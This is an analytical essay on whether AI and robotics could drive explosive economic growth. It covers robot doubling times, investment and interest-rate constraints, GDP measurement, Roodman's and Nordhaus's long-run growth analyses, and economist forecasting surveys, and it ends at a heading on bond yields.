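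*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise gives a 200 percent annual return on a $100,000 robot. These calculations value a robot's work at today's wages, which is reasonable for the first million robots but not for the billionth. If competition from robots cut the price of manual work by 80 percent, the five-month payback would lengthen to two years.

Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at about a year in one place and at "a few years" in another. Doubling every year means annual growth of 100 percent, compared with 26 percent for doubling every three years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

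Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than five years, unless building a factory always takes some minimum time.

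One estimate of the maximum speed comes from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers within days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests a limit of days or weeks for machines. A later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also makes a case for weekly doubling. The comparison shows that physics allows such speeds, but flies grow on ready-made food, whereas a robot factory needs refined metals, motors and computer chips.

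Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to run short before materials do. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 robots, more than 10,000 for every person, if each used as little energy as a human body. That is about a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far, so this limit wouldn't slow the early doublings. They call their paper a rough research note and say that another kind of capital, such as factories or infrastructure, might get cheaper more slowly than robots and slow everything else down.

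### Counting every industry

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) deals with part of that problem by including every industry. Damon Binder, who works at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses input-output tables, which record what each of 402 US industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment and buildings each one holds. He calculates the fastest possible growth if robots replaced all workers and the economy reinvested everything it made. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year. This result would barely change even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they are a small part of total output.

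The automated economy grows so fast mainly because of reinvestment. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, Binder says, it would double every 20 months.

Reinvestment alone can't explain the result, though. For the economy to double every year, each dollar of capital must yield about 70 cents of output a year after depreciation. It yields 29 to 40 cents *before* depreciation in the US economy as a whole, and 48 in manufacturing by Davidson and Hadshar's figures. An economy growing at top speed gets more output from each dollar of capital because it needs fewer houses and shops and runs its equipment for longer hours. The technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes "emergency utilization" of equipment in the version with separate construction delays for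 each industry.

Construction delays matter less than one might expect. Suppose each dollar of capital yields a dollars of output a year after depreciation, the economy reinvests all of it, and a new plant takes L years to start producing. Today's new output comes from investment made L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−g × L), so

g = a × e^(−g × L),

where g is the continuously compounded growth rate. The table uses a value of a that would double the economy every year without delays.

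| Time from investment to first output | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 years |
| 6 months | 70% | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 56% | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 5 years | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 10 years | 16% | 4.6 years |

Delays would have to average almost four years to push growth below 30 percent. A new factory normally takes one to two years to build, according to Davidson and Hadshar, and some ambitious projects have taken less than a year. Building time alone therefore can't justify Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent.

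The automated sector has to start small, however. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats it as a fund that grows on its own while the old economy keeps paying into it. If the old economy contributes a fraction f of GDP each year and every dollar of annual output needs k dollars of capital, the automated sector matches today's GDP after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × k / f) years.

Setting k to 3.5, the present US ratio, gives the following times. These estimates are somewhat conservative because a fast-growing industrial sector would need a lower ratio.

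| Share of GDP invested in the automated sector | If the sector doubles every year | If it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 years | 13.9 years |
| 5% | 5.6 years | 9.3 years |
| 10% | 4.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 20% | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |

If the sector doubles every year and receives 10 percent of GDP, growth in total output passes 10 percent after about two years and 30 percent after almost four. In Binder's more detailed simulation, total output also takes several years to double. Electricity generation grows more slowly than most industries because it needs so much capital, doubling in about four years and again in two more.

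Raw materials other than oil would be a minor obstacle, since mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. Binder expects cheap oil reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that its assumed four hours of battery storage are far too few for reliable solar power. More storage would make energy more expensive and growth slower, to a degree that depends on battery prices.

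### Robots that work well enough

All these calculations start with robots that can already do manual work. Binder argues that such robots would follow quickly from AI that can do any remote job. People have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, so competent control is what most machines lack. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* describes a problem with reliability. A robot that works 99 percent of the time is out of action for about five hours a month, which would cost $3 million if it stopped a production line that loses $10,000 a minute. Many industrial customers therefore want 99.99 percent reliability. The robot maker Agility has achieved this in some specific tasks, but not with a general-purpose robot.

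Working technology also takes time to spread. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker says Waymo basically has working self-driving cars but will need years to replace most taxis, because it must build cars and get regulatory approval.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that companies make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, at about $100,000 each. He expects the cost to fall by 20 percent with each doubling of production, so a thousandfold increase would bring it down to about $11,000. But if production doubled every two years, that increase would take 20 years.

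Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years, which is possible only if existing factories switch to making robots. Car plants are the obvious candidates because robots use similar parts. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that demand would be nearly unlimited if robots could replace manual workers at a fraction of the cost, so high profits would encourage the switch. The switch would still take some years, and it can't begin until the robots are good enough.

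### Saving and interest rates

Rapid expansion also requires people to consume less now, but people who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save. Economists express this with a standard equation for the interest rate.

Let p be impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting a year. Let γ measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer: when consumption rises by 1 percent, the satisfaction from one more dollar falls by γ percent. Someone who saves a dollar today gets 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the interest rate after inflation. If consumption grows at rate g, each of those dollars is worth less by a factor of (1 + g)^γ, and impatience reduces its value by a further factor of 1 + p. Saving breaks even when

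1 + r = (1 + p) × (1 + g)^γ, or approximately r = p + γ × g.

With p at 1 percent, the approximate rates are as follows.

| | Consumption grows 2% a year | Consumption grows 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 3% | 16% |
| γ = 2 | 5% | 31% |

A power plant that earns 10 percent a year attracts investors at the interest rates in the first column but not at those in the second. Fast growth thus raises the cost of financing it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people save less if they think they may not live to spend the money.

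Rearranging the equation as g = (r − p)/γ gives the growth that savers would finance at a given return. Korinek and colleagues put the normal return on capital at 6.5 percent. With γ at 2, that return supports growth of about 2.8 percent, while growth of 15 percent requires a return of 31 percent. Their capital-supply assumption implies a return of less than 9 percent in the extreme scenario, which is another reason to doubt that the scenario's investment boom could happen so quickly.

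High interest rates slow investment less when returns are high. A robot that pays for itself in six months earns 200 percent a year, enough to attract savers even at an interest rate of 31 percent. High rates would then stop people from building houses and roads before they stopped anyone from building robots. They slow investment most early on, while people still do much of the essential work and an extra machine earns only a little more than it does now.

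Foreign capital weakens it too, if the boom is local. Suppose the United States accounts for a quarter of world consumption and grows by 15 percent a year while other countries grow by 3. World consumption then grows by 6 percent, and with γ at 2 the interest rate is 13 percent instead of 31. Foreign capital doesn't help if the whole world is booming. Silicon Continent's *r without g* points out that a boom can also hurt countries that don't share in it, because interest rates move together across open capital markets. European governments could pay more on their debts without any extra growth. The effect depends heavily on the size of the boom. The same article estimates that raising productivity growth by as much as it has fallen since 1950 would add only 1.18 percentage points to interest rates.

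People might also save more than the equation suggests. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model in which uncertainty about an AI boom leads people to save heavily as a precaution, so interest rates rise only moderately. If most of the gains go to a few owners, ordinary households won't expect their own consumption to grow by 15 percent. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If growth brings new things to buy, such as longer life, a future dollar could be worth more than the equation assumes.

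Today's AI investment boom is already sensitive to financing costs. In September 2026 The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* summarised a report by the brokerage Dolat Capital, which said large technology companies were funding AI investment partly with debt and new shares, and that higher bond yields made this harder. The report linked those yields to government borrowing, Japanese monetary policy, and infrastructure and defence spending, so the higher yields aren't evidence that investors expect explosive growth.

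### Firms and regulators

Companies also need time to change how they work. Factories had electric power for about thirty years before new layouts let them benefit from it, and Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took 50 years to change the economy. Growiec and colleagues mention another reason for slow results, the *J-curve*, in which productivity falls before it rises. If a company assigns 3 percent of its staff to redesigning its work for AI, it produces about 3 percent less per employee until the new methods work.

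Binder expects AI to spread faster than earlier technologies such as cars, which needed roads and petrol stations. He compares it to the arrival of skilled workers, who can join an existing company. People have adopted generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet. AI that could do all cognitive work could plan much of the reorganisation firms need in order to use it, and new firms could avoid reorganising by starting out with AI.

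Moll and Imas reject the comparison with new workers. They doubt that automation will be rapid, partly because many jobs are messy and a person can deal with whatever comes up. This objection is strong if AI can do only nine tenths of a job, but much weaker if AI can do all cognitive work, because the problems left over are then mostly physical.

Binder also says slow adoption would only delay an explosion by a few years. That is true if all firms start late and then move together. If some firms adopt AI decades after others, the gains are spread out and growth peaks lower. For example, a 2.7-fold gain in GDP from unlimited cognitive work would add about 10 percentage points a year to growth if it took ten years, but only about 2 points a year if it took 50, as electricity did.

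Binder argues, much as Erdil and Besiroglu do, that banning robot factories in one place would only send them elsewhere. This is convincing for goods that can cross borders. But a robot in Texas can't build an apartment block in New York or look after a child there, so local rules could slow growth in housing, health care and personal services for a long time without stopping factories from expanding.

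### Why more output may add little to GDP

Binder deliberately predicts physical output rather than GDP. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by their share of spending, so a product counts for less as its share shrinks.

Suppose people spend 20 percent of their money on factory goods and 80 percent on services. Automated factories double their output every year, services grow by 2 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5.

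| Year | Share spent on factory goods at the start | Growth in factory output | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 13% |
| 2 | 11% | 100% | 8% |
| 3 | 6% | 100% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 100% | 4% |
| 5 | 2% | 100% | 3% |

After five years the factories make 32 times as much as before, but GDP is only 37 percent higher. Computers' share of income has been falling since 2000, which is a milder case of the same pattern.

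This is the logic behind Moll and Imas's second condition. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people may spend more on scarce physical inputs such as land. They may also spend more on what Imas, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) makes a simpler version of the argument. If AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which are about 20 percent of the US economy, total output would rise by only 20 percent. The article assumes AI will do little for construction or elderly care, but useful robots would undermine that assumption.

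Binder replies that expensive human services don't stop physical production from expanding. That is true, but it doesn't answer a claim about GDP. He has a better answer in his description of an industrial explosion, where most of the output is machinery. In the table, by contrast, consumers buy everything. Investment in machinery counts towards GDP, so as long as owners keep reinvesting half or more of what they produce, industry's share of spending stays high and rapid physical growth shows up in GDP.

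The disagreement then comes down to Moll and Imas's third condition, because investors build machines to sell something eventually. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that an economy based on mass production must decline if people lose the jobs that pay for its products. But every dollar of output is somebody's income, even when it goes to profits instead of wages, so demand falls short only if the people who receive that income neither spend nor invest it. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of it to keep up with their competitors. He also notes that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, though poor people would need the income to buy it.

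GDP can also miss progress, because statisticians find it hard to value new or much better products. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) points out that electricity and consumer goods transformed daily life in the fifty years after 1870 without extreme GDP figures. An AI cure for a common cancer might add little to GDP even though people would value it enormously.

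### Whether double-digit growth needs all five conditions

Moll and Imas's two remaining conditions concern cyber incidents and automated research. Cyber damage would have to increase by about a tenth of GDP *every year* to hold growth at 5 percent when it would otherwise be 15. A single disaster of that size would offset one year's extra growth, and fast growth could then resume unless fear of further attacks discouraged investment.

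Explosive technology growth is not strictly necessary for double-digit economic growth. Binder's model economy doubles every year without any research, and the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from new ideas. Both need a lot of investment instead. Moll and Imas are therefore too strict in requiring all five of their conditions, and their list makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. Fast automation, investment and continued spending on machine-made products might be enough.

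They also argue that the implied incomes sound absurd, since growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. But in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu notes that countries catching up with richer ones have often had double-digit growth. These countries grew by building more of what others had already invented, as Binder's robots would. The precedent is limited because they could import machinery and sell to richer customers, which the world as a whole can't do.

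The conditions are much harder to meet by a fixed date. If AI could do all cognitive work in 2030, reliable robots took another four years, and the automated sector received 10 percent of GDP in investment and then doubled every two years, that sector would match today's GDP in about 2041. Economic growth would pass 10 percent several years earlier, within Moll and Imas's period. If the AI and the robots each took five years longer, growth would probably not pass 10 percent until after that period.

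Moll's public bet on growth has a shorter deadline, the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year. They could lose even if robot factories were doubling every year by then, because the factories might still be too small a part of the economy.

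The 4-to-1 odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth, but the interest-rate equation implies that someone betting on fast growth should want better odds, because they would collect their winnings in a boom, when they would already be richer and extra money would be worth less to them. If they were 50 percent richer than they would otherwise have been and γ is 2, they would need a 36 percent chance of winning to break even. This doesn't apply to MacAskill, because his winnings would go to charities that work on AI safety and other large risks, and those charities might need money most in a boom.

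## The historical growth record as an anchor

US history, taken alone, supports Moll's side of the bet. Electric power, petrol engines and computers all arrived in the past 150 years, yet Jones notes that US growth stayed at roughly 2 percent a year throughout. That pace makes people almost 20 times as rich over 150 years, so the inventions clearly mattered, but none of them raised the growth rate for long. They may have kept growth at 2 percent as older sources of progress ran out. AI could be just as important and still leave growth where it is. In that case, growth would fall below 2 percent without AI, and it would be a mistake to use 2 percent as the no-AI baseline.

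Over a longer window, however, growth has accelerated. Ten thousand years ago the world economy took around 3,000 years to double, according to estimates that Open Philanthropy cites, and it now takes 20 to 30. Growth is now about 100 times faster, and a further tenfold increase would be consistent with that history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, list the choice of time frame among the non-technical assumptions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it.

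### Roodman's extrapolation

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, extrapolated from the long-run record of economic growth. His data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They start with 4 million people each living on $400 a year (in 1990 dollars), a standard figure for bare subsistence, and end with a gross world product of $73.6 trillion. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so the early figures are mostly population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income.

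Steady growth fits these data badly. Hyperbolic growth, in which a bigger economy grows faster, fits them remarkably well. The equation dY/dt = k × Y^c has the solution

Y = constant × (T − t)^(−p), where p = 1/(c − 1).

The growth rate at time t is p/(T − t), where T is the date of the singularity, when output becomes infinite. The growth rate therefore doubles each time the number of years left until T halves. In Roodman's fit, T is 2047. The output levels he gives for the fitted line imply that p is about 1.8 and c is therefore about 1.56.

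| Year | Growth per year on the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.2% |
| 1900 | 1.2% |
| 1960 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 6.6% |
| 2026 | 9% |
| 2040 | 29% |

Roodman then added random shocks, to allow for events like the Black Death. In one of his simulated histories growth explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median explosion comes in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The calculated chance that growth never explodes is 1 in 10^69, which is absurdly precise because the calculation assumes the equation is right. A new version of the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), still gives 2047.

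The equation has a basis in economics. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and each generation every input grows by an amount equal to the economy's output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again.

| Generation | Output if technology grows too | Output if technology stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
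| First | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 1,764 | 8 |

Without better technology, output doubles every generation, which is steady growth. With better technology, output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49. Standard growth models don't show this acceleration because Robert Solow, who developed them in the 1950s, assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. Roodman concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

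Even the accelerating column never reaches infinity, because each step takes a generation. The singularity appears only if innovations come in infinitely small steps and spread instantly. When Roodman adds natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turns into a collapse. He therefore interprets 2047 as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output.

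### Where the fit fails

To test the model, Roodman refitted it using only the data before a given date and checked how well it predicted the next output figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90 percent of the simulated values. All four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. A correct model would err in both directions at random, but this one underestimates output throughout the nineteenth century and overestimates it in recent decades.

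The break from faster-than-exponential growth began in the 1960s. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* also finds faster-than-exponential population growth from the year 0 to about 1970. Output held up better, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up, but it fell behind the fitted curve. It grew by 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, while the curve rose by 5 percent. The curve implies growth of 9 percent for 2026, about three times the usual rate.

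One participant in a forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, argues that fast and slow periods tend to cluster, which Roodman's model ignores, and that the present slow period should therefore delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. This plausible correction would move the median date from 2047 to 2067 or later, changing the expected wait from years to decades.

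Earlier extrapolations of this kind predicted infinite growth by the mid-2020s. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal output and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated, evidently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked only a few years after their data ended.

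### Why population matters

Economists who think growth depends on ideas can explain both the long acceleration and the steady 2 percent. Before about 1880, better technology mostly fed more people. Suppose output is

Y = A × land^¼ × L^¾,

with land fixed and income per person stuck at subsistence. Population L is then proportional to A^4, so a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 4 percent more people. If a constant fraction of people come up with ideas, the research equation becomes

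g = constant × A^(4λ − β).

Growth accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed land's share of income, which is one quarter here. The modern US estimate of r, about one third, would be enough, but it may not apply to ancient farmers.

Falling fertility broke this loop, because better technology no longer led to more people. In models of this kind, steady population growth produces only steady progress. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that these models are therefore consistent with growth not having increased since 1880. They also imply that economic growth will slow as populations stop growing. Roodman considers growth of 2.5 percent or less a reasonable expectation for the world economy this century if one ignores the long-run pattern.

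AI systems that do research could restore the feedback loop between population and ideas by replacing the people who weren't born because birth rates fell. The theory therefore supports faster growth if AI can replace researchers and workers, and continued slow growth otherwise.

Some independent evidence supports the population loop. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had lost contact with one another. Open Philanthropy reports that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and the larger ones may have had other advantages, such as more plants and animals to domesticate.

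### Poor data, and the case for separate jumps

The ancient numbers are much less reliable than the smooth curve suggests. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who produced widely used population estimates, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Several data sets that appear to confirm one another share the same sources. Kremer relied mainly on McEvedy and Jones, and Angus Maddison used them to fill gaps, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The document traces several later series back to six earlier ones.

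Open Philanthropy accepts that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. In that case, the record shows one large jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of thousands of years of acceleration, and there is no smooth curve to extend to 2047. There are many theories of such a one-time change. In a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, farming on limited land holds growth down until technology is good enough for firms to switch to production that needs little land, and growth then rises once. Other economists put more weight on institutions in explaining the change.

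The economist Robin Hanson (2000) combines jumps with steady growth by describing history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own constant rate. The simplest version adds up the output of the modes. For example, an old economy of 100 units might grow by 0.1 percent a year while a new one of 1 unit grows by 3 percent. Total growth starts at 0.13 percent a year and is still only about 0.5 percent after a century, and the new economy takes 160 years to overtake the old one. Before the new mode appeared, nobody could have predicted it from the growth of the total.

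If this description is right, a long period of steady growth is weak evidence against another jump. But history has too few jumps to estimate when another would come or how large it would be. Hansen and Prescott's theory also leaves the question open. It doesn't include a second jump, but full automation would free production from limited labour much as industry freed it from limited land.

### Nordhaus's tests

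Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for warning signs in modern data instead of extrapolating a growth curve. In his example, described in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, labour is constant, capital improves by 10 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (such as computers and software) is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation never changes. After about 70 years, growth is extremely fast.

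Each feature of such an economy can be used as a test. The table compares the results in Nordhaus's working paper, which uses data to about 2015, with an update by Stanford researchers. Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. In his simulation, this happens once capital earns about 80 percent of income.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Original result | Rating in July 2026 |
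|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, but 80% is due only around 2100 | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Passed, but over a century away | Mild to strong |
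| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Failed | Dropped for now, hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His projected dates are less informative than the results of his tests, because the dates assume that slow trends continue in a straight line. For example, capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and AI that rapidly took over tasks would raise it much faster.

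The tests could also miss a different kind of explosion. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, growth can explode while capital's share stays near 37 percent, so the economy would never pass the test on capital's share. The fourth test may even point in the wrong direction. If machines no longer need scarce workers, each dollar of capital can yield more output, so capital would fall relative to output.

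Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the tests, adds new ones on interest rates, energy and supply chains, and expands the set into 12 indicators. For each indicator, the researchers estimate the range of values to expect if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A value above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and a value above the 95th counts as strong evidence. In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence" of transformation.

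Six of the 12 indicators reach at least the mild category, more than the two or three expected by chance. But the two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising before modern AI and have kept rising, so comparing them with 2010 gives them a high score for continuing an old trend. The four mild ones are interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of computing and software. Interest rates were still neutral in an earlier edition by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and they can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Growth in output, TFP and output per hour shows no break.

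### Growth miracles and the frontier

A few countries have grown by close to 10 percent a year for long periods. By official figures, China averaged nearly 10 percent for three decades after 1978, and Japan's economy grew by more than 9 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022, one of the highest figures for a single year, when new offshore oil fields were starting up. All three countries could use technology that others had already developed, and the oil companies in Guyana brought in the equipment and sold the oil abroad.

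Catch-up growth lasts only until a country closes its income gap with the leading countries. A country with a tenth of the leaders' income that grows by 10 percent a year, while they grow by 2 percent, closes the gap in about 30 years. Open Philanthropy says catch-up also explains why world growth rose between 1900 and 1960, even though income per person in the leading countries was growing at a constant rate.

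Growth accounting shows what a leading economy would need. If capital grows as fast as output, then

TFP growth = (1 − capital share) × (output growth − labour growth).

With the labour force growing by 0.33 percent a year, as Korinek and colleagues assume, this gives the following requirements.

| Capital's share of income | TFP growth needed for 10% growth | TFP growth needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
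| 40% (today) | 5.8% | 17.8% |
| 60% | 3.9% | 11.9% |
| 80% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

At today's capital share, 10 percent growth would require total factor productivity (TFP) to grow almost 6 percent a year, compared with the 1 percent assumed for the no-AI path. Poor countries got part of such gains by copying existing technology, but leading countries would have to invent new technology. Automation lowers the TFP growth required by raising capital's share.

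The other obstacle is the amount of investment required. At the present US ratio of capital to GDP and with 5 percent annual depreciation, growth of 10 percent a year would require investing about half of GDP, and growth of 30 percent a year would require investing more than all of it.

AI might put rich countries in a position similar to China's in 1978. If automated research produced decades' worth of usable designs and methods in a few years, every economy would be far behind what was technically possible and could grow by catching up. This is roughly what Moll and Imas have in mind when they expect the economy to follow AI's capabilities slowly. The growth miracles suggest that 10 percent growth is possible in that position, twice the top of their baseline. But most poor countries have had the same opportunity and grown much more slowly.

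These precedents all involve economies in which people did most of the work. While that remains true, history points to decades rather than years, since even the most successful large countries, with plenty to copy, grew at only around 10 percent a year. The speed of the old population loop doesn't show how fast growth would be after full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that, under this theory, the fastest long-run growth should be close to the fastest population growth, which is a few percent a year. AI systems and robots wouldn't have that limit. How quickly they multiplied would depend on what they cost and how long they took to build, which neither the 150-year record nor the 12,000-year one measures.

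## What forecasters, financial markets and economic data show

In forecasting surveys, most economists expect US growth to stay close to its usual rate, even if AI becomes better than people at most kinds of work. The most detailed evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. It collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts work at AI companies or policy organisations, and the superforecasters have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

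The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents spent eight hours on it on average. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it. Of the 69 economists who took part, just two came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, that the researchers had tried to recruit.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

The survey described three scenarios for how capable AI might be by the end of 2030. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table shows the average probability the economists gave each scenario and their median growth forecast if it happens.

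| Scenario | What AI can do | Probability | GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks; robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

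Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. All groups considered it the least likely of the three.

The rapid scenario assumes much more capable AI than Anthropic's extreme scenario, which assumes no progress in robotics. Yet the economists' growth forecast is well below the 5.4 percent that Anthropic's model gives for 2030 in its *substantial* scenario. This is partly because AI could reach the rapid level as late as December 2030, a year after the forecast period ends. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are therefore more informative.

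| Median forecast of GDP growth per year | All things considered, 2045–2049 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–2049 | Range for rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Each range runs from the median of respondents' 10th-percentile forecasts to the median of their 90th-percentile forecasts. Even the top of the AI experts' range is less than a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth. A small minority of experts forecast growth well above 10 percent.

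The economists' combined answers imply a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 8.4 percent in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. They give that scenario a 14 percent probability, so the chance of such growth through it is about 1.4 percent.

The survey asked about growth in only two five-year periods, so respondents who expected a boom in the 2030s could not report it. But few economists seem to have expected one. Their median forecast for household income in 2050 under rapid AI progress is $100,000, only 24 percent more than in 2023 after inflation. A boom would fit that forecast only if nearly all the gains went to people with above-average incomes.

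### Why the economists expect so little

In their written explanations, the economists most often said that new technology takes decades to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The economists' caution about the near future seems to come mainly from slow adoption. In the rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. If AI raises productivity in those hours by 57 percent, as in Anthropic's substantial scenario, the task formula gives a TFP gain of about 5.6 percent. The economists forecast TFP growth of 2 percent a year for five years, about one point above the recent average, and that extra point a year adds up to roughly the same gain.

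Their forecasts for the late 2040s are harder to reconcile. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects TFP to grow by 2.5 percent a year and workers to receive 45 percent of output. If capital grows as fast as output, output per worker grows by 2.5/0.45, or 5.6 percent a year. Even if falling participation shrank the workforce by half a percent a year, GDP would grow by about 5 percent. That is close to the AI experts' forecast and well above the economists' 3.5 percent. The economists may expect capital to grow more slowly than output, or they may not have checked their answers against each other.

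Karger and colleagues also tested Cunningham's claim that forecasters disagree about AI rather than about economics. They split the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 into its sources. More than 80 percent comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 percent from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth, and 0.3 percent from disagreement about how far AI will advance.

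This counts against Cunningham's explanation, but only for the economists surveyed. Almost none of them expect explosive growth, so their differences can't explain why Acemoglu and the builders of GATE disagree. The rapid scenario also ranges from AI that barely surpasses people to AI that far surpasses them, so respondents may have imagined different versions of it.

### Whether the panels underestimate AI

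The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier. A single upward revision proves little, but repeated ones would suggest that the forecasts start out too low. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey prominently displayed historical growth data, which may have kept answers close to past rates.

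The economists' growth forecasts depend only weakly on how fast they expect AI to progress. If they became certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. A separate panel considered that scenario more likely in February 2026 and still made almost the same economic forecasts. For growth to reach 15 or 30 percent, the panels would have to be wrong about how very capable AI affects an economy. They have no track record on that question because nobody has seen such AI in use.

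### What bond yields imply

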